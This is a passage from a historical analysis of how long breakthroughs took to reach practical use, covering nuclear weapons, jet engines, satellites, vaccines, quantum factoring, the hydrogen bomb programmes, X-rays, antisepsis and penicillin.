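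Production determined when the uranium bomb was ready. In August 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, told the Army's chief of staff that one would almost certainly be ready by August 1, 1945. The attack came five days after that date. Earlier forecasts had been less accurate. In March 1942, for example, Bush had told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. By August 1944, the design was largely settled and the plants were running or under construction.

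Other countries knew about fission too, and their lags were much longer. Gosling reports that Germany was little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. France fell in 1940, Britain could not afford a full programme while fighting for survival, and Japan was short of materials. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960, between about 11 and 21 years after fission was discovered. The physics was the same for all of them, so the American figure of 80 months shows how fast a very rich country could move once it decided to pay for a bomb.

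### Why the first nuclear weapon was already useful

Korzekwa thinks the atomic bomb was an exception to the usual pattern of poor first versions because its makers were in a hurry, worked in secret and had very little material. With more time and plutonium, the scientists would probably have built a cruder device first to check the principle. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki had essentially the same design as the device tested at Trinity 24 days earlier.

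The physics also made a weak first bomb unlikely. A chain reaction dies out unless there is enough material, packed closely enough, for each split to cause at least one more on average. Below that threshold a device hardly explodes, but above it a few kilograms can release as much energy as thousands of tons of conventional explosive. A first aeroplane can fly a few metres and be improved from there, but a bomb that only just reaches the threshold and holds together for a moment is already far more powerful than any conventional one. Even so, some of the project's scientists expected the test device to fail completely.

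The bomb looks like less of an exception if we start with the chain reaction. Fermi's reactor, the first device to sustain one, produced about half a watt on its first run in December 1942, too little to light a torch bulb. Like most other inventions, the nuclear reactor had a first version of no practical use, but the bomb's designers could learn from it without setting off an explosion.

### Why the jet engine waited until 1944

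Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. In his design, a compressor squeezes incoming air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out. The turbine drives the compressor, and the energy left in the gas pushes the aircraft forward.

Jet engines were hard to build because the turbine has to power the compressor before any power is left for thrust. Suppose that with perfect parts the turbine would supply 200 units of power and the compressor would need 100. If both are 90% efficient, the turbine supplies 180 and the compressor takes 111, which leaves 69. If both are 70% efficient, the turbine supplies 140 and the compressor needs 143, so the engine can't keep running. The turbines and compressors of 1930 were closer to the second case. Burning the fuel hotter would have helped,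 but the metals available then soon failed at such temperatures.

The Air Ministry judged the idea impractical. It offered no money and did not keep the patent secret, and in 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse rather than pay a £5 renewal fee. Private backers then founded a company, Power Jets, with about £2,000 to start, and about a year later, in April 1937, Whittle ran an engine on a test bench. Lack of money therefore probably caused much of the early delay, although compressors and alloys had also improved since 1930.

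In Germany, Hans von Ohain independently developed a jet engine with money from the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. It powered the first jet flight on August 27, 1939, five days before Germany invaded Poland. Britain's first jet flew in May 1941.

Jets took another three years to reach combat, even with two governments at war paying for them. The engines now worked, but manufacturers still had to make them reliable and produce them in quantity. In Britain, Power Jets and the car maker Rover quarrelled over the design until Rolls-Royce took over Rover's part of the work in early 1943. In Germany, Junkers had to redesign its engine to use much less nickel and chromium, which were scarce. The production version often lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

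The German Messerschmitt Me 262 first flew on jet power alone in July 1942, and both it and the British Gloster Meteor went into action in the last week of July 1944. A shortage of engines would have delayed the Me 262 even without Adolf Hitler's demand that it carry bombs, which often gets the blame. Whittle first ran an engine exactly halfway through the 174 months. More money in the early 1930s could have shortened the first half, but the second half took more than seven years despite the war.

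### From a new weapon to more military power

The Me 262 was much faster than Allied fighters, but Germany had too few of them, too few trained pilots and too little fuel to change the course of the war. A weapon can therefore enter combat long before it affects who wins.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the second kind of change a military innovation, a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights that is meant to make it more effective. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the aircraft carrier as an example. The British navy invented it in 1918 and at first valued it mainly for aircraft that could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield. Japan sent six carriers against Pearl Harbor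 in 1941, 23 years after the first carrier. Britain had also used carrier aircraft to attack, hitting Italian battleships at Taranto a year earlier.

In another of his examples, from the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly, and other armies then reorganised to copy it.

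Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that who benefits from such changes depends on who can meet two requirements, money and organisational change. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. An innovation requires more organisational change if it disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

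If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich powers can buy it and become stronger. If it is cheap but disrupts those habits, newer or smaller forces may gain on established ones. If it requires little money and little change in habits, it spreads quickly and nobody keeps an advantage for long. Carrier warfare requires a great deal of both money and change, so few countries have mastered it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China's navy was only starting to become competent after two decades of work.

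It is hard to measure an organisation's capacity to change before it has tried. When Horowitz studied the spread of suicide bombing, he used a terrorist group's age as the measure, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, critics replied that a group's size was a better measure. If the result depends on the choice of measure, the theory is more useful for identifying what to examine than for predicting how many years adoption will take.

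Even a large military advantage may not give a country control over its rivals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with much better AI still could not safely invade a rival whose nuclear forces were well protected, because the rival could retaliate with them.

### Electricity took decades to change armed forces

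Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change military power more slowly than single weapons do. Such a technology has uses throughout an armed force, and each may need its own equipment, skills and changes in organisation. It also strengthens the force indirectly, by making the country's factories more productive. In their account, electricity had its full military effect only around the Second World War, although the first practical generators date from the 1860s.

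Radio illustrates the delay. The British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but the US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 and took another 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their own ships. Aircraft radios worked very poorly in the First World War, and Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set until 1938, half a century after Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

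Electricity affected warfare through searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of guns. Forecasters in the 1880s and 1890s had expected electric shocks and deadly rays on the battlefield, but the rays never arrived.

The other main example in *Engines of power*, the electric firing of guns, is weaker evidence. The paper lists the alternating-current motor of 1886 as the enabling invention but dates the British navy's introduction of electric firing to the early 1870s, so the example can't show how long an application takes to follow a breakthrough. It does show slow diffusion, since only half of the British battle fleet had electrically coordinated gunfire by 1914.

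Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to find out who gained from electricity. Russia was strong in some narrow areas, such as electric mines, and Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn from Russian experts on them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people, and in the First World War it could not make enough of the equipment it had been importing. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans read the Russians' unencrypted radio messages and took 100,000 prisoners.

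Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special role for electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, another new technology of the period that required a much narrower set of skills. Russia kept up much better with these. Its main class of submarine in the Baltic sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 in that sea over the whole war. This supports Ding and Dafoe's argument, but a comparison of two countries and two technologies cannot rule out other explanations.

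The submarine is also their example of a fast military technology. They count from 1900, when the US Navy got its first modern submarine, and their *Supplementary Appendix* lists 77 submarines for Britain and 58 for France by 1913. But the appendix also lists a functional submarine in 1776. Counting from 1776 would make the submarine slower than electricity, and it is hard to say which stage of electricity matches the submarine of 1900, which navies could already buy.

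Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about what happens when a technology is mainly commercial. Horowitz expects it to spread quickly between armed forces, as railways did because merchants everywhere wanted to move goods faster. That would shrink the leader's advantage. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can own a generator without being electrified, and that countries with many engineers and strong suppliers will use the technology best. Both views can be right, because commercial technology may reach many forces early while only a few of them manage to use it widely.

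### How far the wartime cases generalise

War made governments willing to spend more. Funding for the bomb project grew from a $6,000 grant to nearly $2 billion in under six years, which was still modest compared with other war spending. Brookings estimates that, in 1996 dollars, the project cost $20 billion up to August 1945 and American tanks cost $64 billion. The government could also afford to fund alternatives it might not need. It spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water, a possible substitute for graphite in reactors, but never used their output on a large scale.

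More money didn't make every approach succeed in time. The Manhattan Project dropped the gas centrifuge in 1942 because of engineering problems, and the centrifuge became the standard way to enrich uranium only decades later. Lists of wartime inventions usually leave out such failures.

The length of the war also limited the lags that a historian can find. A breakthrough made in early 1940 had to reach the field within about 67 months to count as a weapon of the Second World War, and the magnetron and the proximity fuze are in the table partly because they did. The United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima only eight days before Japan surrendered. If the bomb had taken a few weeks longer, the date of its first working version would have barely changed, but the United States might never have used it in war.

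In peacetime, the lag to first combat use can instead overstate how long a weapon took to develop, because a finished weapon can't be used in combat until there is a war. The US Army accepted an aeroplane in 1909, two years before Italy first flew one in combat. A war in 1909 might have shortened the lag without any change in the technology.

The dates of first working versions are therefore a better guide to how fast engineers can work, though the time needed to reach one varies widely. Engineers took six months to turn the magnetron into an experimental radar and 79 months to turn fission into a bomb. The wartime cases are best read as examples of what a government can achieve when it accepts high costs, duplicated work and unfinished testing. Without those conditions, we should expect a similar project to take longer.

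## What happened when the design was ready before the breakthrough?

A design prepared in advance can save only the time needed to design it, which was a small part of the delay in most of the cases below. In some cases, the design was ready but a necessary part or physical effect was missing, as when plans for satellites existed before there was a large enough rocket. In others, a funded programme had its staff and most of its materials but lacked one idea. The hydrogen bomb is the best-documented of these programmes, and at least four countries each tested one within 21 months of finding the missing idea.

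### Designs that waited for a part

The table splits each lag into the wait for the missing piece and the time from there to the first practical use.

| Design | Missing piece | Wait for it | From there to first practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain reaction, 1934 | Fission, December 1938 | 4½ years | 6 years 8 months (atomic bomb) |
| Tsiolkovsky's space rocket, 1903 | A working liquid-fuelled rocket, 1926 | 23 years | 18½ years (V-2 missile) |
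| Clarke's communication satellites, 1945 | A rocket that could reach orbit, October 1957 | 12 years | 7 years (television relay) |
| RAND's satellite study, 1946 | A rocket that could reach orbit, October 1957 | 11 years | 2½ years (weather satellite) |
| Stabilised spike protein, 2017 | Genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, January 2020 | 2½ years | 11 months (Moderna's vaccine) |
| Shor's code-breaking algorithm, 1994 | A large, reliable quantum computer | 32 years so far | – |

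The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a British patent in June 1934, but he didn't know which element could sustain the reaction. His patent was closer to a list of requirements than to a working design. In its main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, with each reaction causing only one more, so the process could never have grown into an explosion. The process also relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed.

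Szilard had given up by the end of 1938. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing the metal indium without success and writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He heard about fission in January 1939, before the letter arrived.

Szilard then knew what to look for, and by March he and a colleague at Columbia University had detected the neutrons that fission releases. A group in Paris found them at about the same time without having seen Szilard's secret patent. In early May, according to the French weapons physicist Pierre Billaud, the Paris group registered three secret patents of its own, including one on a chain reaction in uranium. Szilard's head start therefore saved at most a few weeks of physics, and making the bomb material still took years. The head start may have saved more time in politics, because he helped write the letter from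 Albert Einstein that led President Roosevelt to set up a uranium committee.

### Rockets and satellites

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a calculation of how fast a rocket could go:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres per second. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a gunpowder rocket with an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second would have to weigh nearly 3,000 times as much full as empty to reach that speed. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, which lowers the ratio to about six. Tsiolkovsky correctly favoured liquid fuel based on his calculation, but engineers still had to invent the pumps, cooling and steering. His calculation probably saved the first rocket builders in America and Germany little time, because Robert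 Goddard and Hermann Oberth worked out the same relation themselves.

The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites could relay radio and telephone signals around nearly the whole world. Each would orbit once a day, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and so stay over the same spot on the ground. Clarke pictured crewed stations, but the transistor, invented two years later, made small unattended satellites practical. Even this successful design therefore lacked a part that Clarke did not know it needed. John Pierce of Bell Labs worked through the options for communication satellites from scratch in 1954, which suggests that Clarke's article saved the eventual builders little work.

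Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay on planning future technologies around AI labour, uses Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to show that calculations about what is possible can be right decades ahead. It warns that these examples are hand-picked and that the record might look much worse if failures were included. Correctly predicting that a technology is possible is also a lower standard than shortening the wait for it.

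A lack of funding can delay a design, just as a missing part can. In a May 1946 study, Project RAND, a research group then at Douglas Aircraft, told the US Army Air Forces that the United States could launch a satellite in about five years for around $150 million. The government did not pay for one, and the first American satellite flew almost 12 years after the study.

In September 1956 the Army flew a rocket that might have put a small object into orbit, but the government had given the satellite job to another project, so the top stage carried no fuel. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik a year later. On November 8, 1957, the Army got permission to try, and 84 days later it put Explorer 1 into orbit with a rocket of nearly the same design. Earlier permission could therefore have brought the launch forward by up to 16 months.

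### A vaccine designed in two days

Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process. A vaccine works best if it trains the immune system on the spike's earlier shape, but the spike tends to spring out of that shape. By 2017, American researchers working on MERS, a coronavirus identified in 2012, had found that replacing each of two building blocks in the spike with a stiffer one held it in the earlier shape. Meanwhile, Moderna was developing vaccines from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Adapting such a vaccine to a new virus mainly requires changing those instructions.

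Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the vaccine's sequence on January 13. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use 340 days later, on December 18.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Making and checking the first batch, and getting permission for a trial | January 13 – March 16 | 63 |
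| Small trials for safety and dose | March 16 – July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the main result | July 27 – November 30 | 126 |
| Regulators' review | November 30 – December 18 | 18 |

Testing in people took 259 of the 340 days. Much of this time could not be shortened with more money or staff. In the large trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second. They then had to wait for enough people to fall ill, which would have taken longer in a milder epidemic. The main analysis found 185 cases among those who got a placebo and 11 among those who got the vaccine, a reduction of 94%.

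Production added little time, because the US government ordered 100 million doses in August 2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Vaccinating people took longer. About half of American adults were fully vaccinated, with any vaccine, by late May 2021, more than 16 months after the sequence came out.

The time saved by the stabilised spike is harder to estimate. The research had taken several years, so Moderna could not have repeated it in 2020 without a serious delay. But the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca used a spike without the two changes, and Britain authorised their vaccine on December 30, 12 days after Moderna's was authorised. The Oxford team had also prepared, by testing its method on MERS. Without the stabilised design, the world would probably still have had a vaccine by the end of 2020, though perhaps a less effective one. Having a tested way to make vaccines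 saved more time than having this protein ready.

### An algorithm still waiting for its computer

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure because an ordinary computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but can't recover them from the product in any practical time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could recover them quickly. His method factors a number *N* by choosing a smaller number *a* that shares no factor with it, then finding the smallest positive *r* for which *a*^*r* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. If *r* is even, *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with *N*.

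For example, suppose *N* is 15 and *a* is 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, so *r* is 4. Then 7² − 1 is 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 is 50, which shares the factor 5. When *N* is hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers take too long to find *r*, and a quantum computer would speed up this step. Researchers at IBM factored 15 this way on a quantum computer in 2001, but 25 years after that first working version, the algorithm still has no practical use.

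The obstacle is the hardware. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make so many errors that a long calculation needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to less than one million, with a running time of less than a week.

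Two proposals in 2026 needed far fewer qubits. In February, Iceberg Quantum's Pinnacle Architecture used more compact error correction to cut the number to about 100,000, according to Quantum Computing Report. In March, Cain and colleagues proposed a machine that would use as few as 10,000 atoms as qubits. PostQuantum's *Quantum Breakthrough Slashes Qubit Needs for RSA-2048 Factoring* notes that this machine would take much longer to run, and that nobody has built either design.

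Only the 2019 and 2025 figures are directly comparable, as PostQuantum points out, because the 2026 proposals assume different kinds of machine. The 2025 figure is a twentieth of the 2019 one, even though it assumes no better hardware. Better designs can therefore shorten the wait by reducing the hardware still needed. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* compares the 10,000-atom proposal with the largest array of such atoms so far, which has 6,100. The real gap is wider than the difference in atom count, because holding atoms in place is far easier than running a long calculation on them without errors.

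Defenders have had a long warning because the design came early. The US standards agency NIST asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Its draft timetable would rule out RSA after 2035. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used a new method for agreeing on secret keys. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued software, have been slower to change, and so has equipment that is hard to update.

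Defenders also need to change their encryption well before the computer arrives, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose an organisation needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and will take eight years to change its encryption. Messages it sends just before it finishes must stay secret until 18 years from now, so it is safe only if a large enough quantum computer is more than 18 years away. An attacker who got such a machine would already have the algorithm and perhaps a store of messages, so the first practical use could follow very quickly.

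### The hydrogen bomb: programmes that waited for an idea

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and uses a fission bomb to start it. For years, weapons scientists in several countries could not find an arrangement that would burn the fusion fuel efficiently. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller solved the problem at Los Alamos in early 1951 with a two-stage design. The table shows when each country found this design. "Full test" means a country's first successful two-stage explosion of about one megaton (a million tons of TNT) or more.

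| Country | First fission test | Key idea | First full test | Fission test to full test | Key idea to full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Late January 1951 | November 1, 1952 | 88 months | 21 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | March–April 1954 | November 22, 1955 | 75 months | 19–21 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | Unknown | November 8, 1957 | 61 months | Probably under 41 months |
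| China | October 1964 | October 29 – November 5, 1965 | June 17, 1967 | 32 months | 19–20 months |
| France | February 1960 | Early April 1967 | August 24, 1968 | 102 months | 17 months |

Countries differed by a factor of three in how long they took to get from their first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Among the four countries where the date of the key idea is known, the time from idea to test differed by only a few months. Most of the difference between them therefore came from how long they took to find the idea, which depended partly on when their governments began to press for it. These programmes are the closest historical match to Bostrom's project that is missing only one insight, and each still needed about a year and a half of work after finding the idea.

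Building took up most of that time. Los Alamos decided on a full-scale test in September 1951, about eight months after Ulam's idea, and carried it out 14 months later. Going from commitment to full test took 11 months in the Soviet Union, 18 in China and 11 in France. Political deadlines may explain some of the similarity. Chinese leaders brought their test forward from October to July 1967 to beat France, and President Charles de Gaulle had told his ministers that France must have a hydrogen bomb by 1968.

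### What each country already had

By the end of 1950, the United States had exploded eight fission bombs and was preparing a related fusion experiment for May 1951, but it had not prepared the solid fuel that a usable weapon would need. According to *The American Effort* (1996), a history in the magazine *Physics Today*, construction of the fuel plant began only in May 1952, and fuel remained insufficient until spring 1954. The device tested in 1952 used liquid fuel. It exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT but was not a deliverable weapon. American crews first dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in May 1956, more than five years after the idea.

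The Soviet Union started to organise production of the solid fuel in 1950, four years before its physicists found the two-stage principle. *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov) recounts that it used this fuel in a simpler, single-stage bomb in August 1953. In March 1954, an American test showed that a much better design must exist. Soviet physicists had already ruled out the alternatives, and they found the two-stage principle within weeks. Their first full test used a bomb dropped from an aircraft, six months before the first American drop. The Soviet Union found the principle three years after the United States, but it caught up because it had the fuel ready.

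China had a fission bomb, a suitable bomber and a theory group that had worked on fusion since 1960. Its scientists also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but not how to make one work. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how they searched foreign newspapers from 1945 on, including every issue of the *New York Times*, and found one sentence about Teller's "brilliant idea". In Shanghai in autumn 1965, a programmer entered a wrong number and got a promising three-megaton result. The mistake gave the team a clue, and the physicist Yu Min soon worked out the principle.

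China tested a reduced-yield version on December 28, 1966, 14 months after Yu's idea. Many Chinese experts count that test as the country's first hydrogen bomb. The team had also kept working on a less advanced bomb in case the new design failed. China never needed this backup, but the team saved work by reusing some of its parts, including the outer shell, in the full-scale bomb of June 1967.

Britain's dates are the least certain. The government decided to build a hydrogen bomb in June 1954, 41 months before the successful test in November 1957. Norris (1992), in *Questions on the British H-Bomb*, found no record of who had the key idea or when. In January 1955 Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that British experts were confident they had the secret, but he was keen to impress an ally, so his letter is weak evidence about the physics. The date of the first success is also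 disputed. Britain's test of May 15, 1957 released less energy than expected, but RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* argues that it showed the scientists were on the right track. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* counts the 1.8-megaton explosion that November as the first success. The scientists needed the months between the two tests to correct the design.

France had fission bombs, powerful American computers and a good idea of which fuel to use, but its defence ministry refused for years to pay for fusion research. Billaud, who ran the main design laboratory until 1966, reports that in April 1967 the physicist Michel Carayol wrote a short note containing the solution. Carayol did little to promote it, and his superior went on with his own designs. In September a senior British scientist passed on a hint through the French military attaché in London, which confirmed that Carayol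 was right. France tested a hydrogen bomb 11 months later. Billaud estimates that the hint saved only one or two months, because the laboratory had already agreed to include Carayol's design in its next tests. Billaud was well placed to know, but he had a personal interest in French scientists getting the credit.

### Ideas and designs that people ignored

Carayol's note was one of several early versions of the idea. In May 1946 the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a patent at Los Alamos on a forerunner of the two-stage principle. Counting from then, the American lag would be 77 months instead of 21. *The American Effort* explains that mathematical modelling was not yet good enough to develop the proposal. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov suggested a general two-stage scheme in January 1949. Counting from then, the Soviet lag would be 82 months.

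Fuchs was also a Soviet spy and passed on his plans, but according to Goncharov, Soviet physicists treated them as a backup and did not analyse them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the American physicist Hans Bethe thought Fuchs's information would have led the Soviet programme to the same dead end as the American one. Either way, the plans contained part of the answer but did not help people who couldn't tell which part was right. The short lags in the table are measured from when scientists found a version they could develop, a moment historians can identify only because they know what worked.

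Some designs went unused even though they needed no breakthrough. In 1912 the Australian inventor Lancelot de Mole sent the British War Office a design for a tracked armoured vehicle, and the War Office rejected it. He tried again in 1915, and officials told him they could do nothing without a working model. He couldn't afford one, so he had to find backing, and a Melbourne firm built a one-eighth scale model in 1917. He then joined the army to get himself and the model to England.

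One committee liked the model and recommended it to a second. After waiting six weeks for news, de Mole went to London in March 1918 and found the model in a government basement, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Model prototype De Mole Tank*. The second committee had never seen it. By then, British tanks had been in combat for 18 months, and their designers had not known of his work.

After the war, a royal commission on awards to inventors called de Mole's design "a brilliant invention" that in some respects surpassed the tanks Britain used, according to Virtual War Memorial Australia's *De Mole, Lancelot Eldin*. But the commission gave him no award, because he could not show that his design had influenced those tanks. The government paid him a little under £1,000 for his expenses. Hansard's *War Invention Claims (Mr. de Mole)* records a minister defending that sum in Parliament.

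De Mole's design might have saved Britain some months, but probably not four years. In 1912 there were no trenches to cross, so the army had little reason to pay for tanks. Serious work began in February 1915 and produced a successful prototype in about 11 months. Tanks went into battle eight months later. De Mole's drawings could have shortened only the 11 months of development. Even that is uncertain, because nobody built his vehicle at full size, and an army engineer who examined the design in 1924 criticized its weight, steering and power.

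We know about de Mole because tanks later became important and a commission went looking for their inventors. A design for something that never became important would have received less attention. The historian Nicole Cama notes that most of the inventions Australians submitted during the First World War never reached the War Office, and that Britain adopted very few of those that did. Some may have been as good as de Mole's, and many were surely useless. A list of famous early designs therefore has the same survivorship bias as samples of successful technologies. To measure how often a ready design saves time, a historian would have to start with a complete set of submissions, such as everything the War Office received in 1912, and trace what happened to each design.

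## What made some lags short?

Lags have been shortest when people already owned most of what they needed and could quickly see that the new thing worked. Money and urgency also helped, especially with production, but they could not make up for missing knowledge. The best evidence comes from comparing cases that are alike in most respects, such as two advances in surgery about 20 years apart, or two ways of making the same drug. No pair differs in only one respect, so other explanations are possible for every comparison.

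### X-rays used equipment that laboratories already had

Röntgen discovered X-rays on November 8, 1895, while experimenting with a Crookes tube, an almost airless glass tube that carries an electric current. He announced the discovery on December 28. *Roentgen's Discovery*, a medical journal article from March 1896, listed the apparatus: an induction coil to supply high voltage, a Crookes tube and photographic plates. William Crookes had described his own experiments with such tubes in 1879, according to *The Atlanta Society of Medicine* (1904). Physicists therefore had an equipment overhang, meaning that they already had the apparatus but did not know it could produce X-rays.

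Monville and Dondelinger (2025), in *Rectification*, trace the following weeks day by day. A Vienna newspaper published the news on January 5, 1896. Two days later the New York *Sun* described in 44 words how to produce the rays, so American physicists could start work without waiting for a translation of Röntgen's paper. On February 3, Edwin Frost in New Hampshire took the first American X-ray for a medical diagnosis. Before February 6, a surgeon in Munich had used an X-ray to find a needle in a patient's hand and had removed it. The first practical use came within six weeks of the announcement.

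Researchers who lacked a part could often borrow it. Michael Pupin, a physicist at Columbia College in New York, got a high-voltage machine from a local company and a better tube from another college. Inventors' memoirs can make a short lag look even shorter. Pupin later claimed to have taken America's first X-ray on January 2, but his 1896 articles show that he began on February 1.

Even poor X-ray images were useful. Pupin's exposures lasted about an hour, and his first picture of a lawyer's hand full of shotgun pellets was unreadable. A second attempt four days later showed about 72 pellets. A surgeon mainly needed to know where a pellet or needle was, and a rough shadow could show that. X-rays are an exception to the pattern Korzekwa describes, in which first versions have little practical value.

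The laser also gave doctors a new tool from physics, but it took 18 months to reach its first eye patient. Röntgen had found a new effect in a familiar device, whereas nobody else owned the device Maiman built, which fits the idea that existing equipment shortened the lag for X-rays. Burning a spot on a retina is also riskier than X-raying a hand, which could explain some of the extra time.

Comparing different users of the same technology is cleaner. Physics laboratories took X-rays within weeks of their discovery, but hospitals and towns had to buy the apparatus. *Croatian Society of Radiology (1928–2008), the Croatian Medical Association* dates the first medical use in the region to 1897, in Rijeka. Zagreb followed in 1901, and Split and Dubrovnik in 1905. The towns probably also had less money and fewer trained people than the laboratories, so equipment may not explain the whole gap.

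Nobody had to prove that X-rays were safe, either. According to *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim*, early use was mostly unrestricted and people paid little attention to the dangers. *The Hospital. Nursing Section* describes how doctors gradually learned that frequent exposure inflamed the skin of patients and staff. If a regulator had demanded a year of safety data, the first medical use would have come in 1897 at the earliest.

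### Why anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis

On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton used ether to keep a patient from feeling an operation at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. A medical journal reported the method a month later. According to Atul Gawande's *Slow Ideas* (2013), surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world were using it by the following June. Within seven years, nearly every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

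Antisepsis, the killing of germs on hands, instruments and wounds, took much longer to be adopted. When the surgeon Joseph Lister published his carbolic acid method in 1867, infection killed up to half of patients after major operations. Lister reported that his Glasgow wards had gone nine months without a case of either of two of the most feared hospital infections, according to *The Greatest of the Victorians*. But 20 years later, surgeons at the hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether still washed their hands carelessly and operated in coats stiff with old blood.

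Gawande considers three explanations for why surgeons adopted ether faster than antisepsis and finds that none accounts for the difference. Both methods could bring surgeons more paying patients, both conflicted with what surgeons believed, and both were awkward to use. The ether inhaler needed constant adjustment, and a wrong dose of chloroform, the main alternative to ether, could kill. Gawande instead attributes the gap to two differences. Ether stopped pain immediately and visibly, while antisepsis prevented infections that would have appeared well after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's own work calmer, while the carbolic acid used for antisepsis burned the surgeon's hands.

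A delayed and uncertain benefit is hard for one surgeon to detect. Suppose infection kills 40% of a surgeon's patients and antisepsis cuts that to 20%. If the surgeon tries it on ten patients and compares them with the previous ten, there is about a 22% chance that the new group will have at least as many deaths as the old one. With ether, one patient is enough to show that it works. Careless use made the test of antisepsis even less reliable, because a surgeon who skipped a step might see no benefit and blame the method.

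Burned hands and invisible germs cannot fully explain the speed of adoption, though, because it varied between countries that all faced both problems. An observer in *Abstracts and Gleanings* reported that German surgeons were united behind Lister's method, but that a large Paris hospital had known nothing of it in 1875. The observer blamed part of the resistance on Lister's germ theory, which many surgeons rejected. In London, medical students feared that knowing Lister's method would count against them in examinations, according to *Lord Lister* (1918). Local teachers and leaders could evidently speed up or slow down a method's adoption.

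The size of the gap also depends on the milestone. In 1882 the Chicago surgeon Edmund Andrews reported in *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* that most American surgeons accepted the main principles of antisepsis, though not all of Lister's procedures. His evidence was an informal inquiry in three cities. If acceptance of the principles is the milestone, the lag was about 15 years, but consistent practice took longer. Even 15 years is twice as long as anaesthesia took to reach nearly every hospital.

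### What money did for penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria, and he named the active substance penicillin. It was unstable, and he could not purify it. Korzekwa attributes a delay of about ten years largely to scepticism and confusion about penicillin's chemistry and its value as a treatment. Fleming himself thought it was suitable only for surface infections.

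*The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how interest in penicillin revived. In the 1930s, German and French researchers developed the sulfa drugs, which showed that a chemical could cure bacterial infections inside the body. In 1939 Howard Florey assembled a team at Oxford that included the chemist Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley, who worked out how to grow more of the mould. The team infected eight mice and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning the four untreated mice had died and the treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated its first patient, a policeman, who improved within a day but died after the supply ran out.

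A single university team overcame the main scientific obstacle before the United States organised mass production. A similar team might have succeeded in 1930 if someone had funded it, but nobody tried, so we can't tell how much funding could have shortened the decade-long delay.

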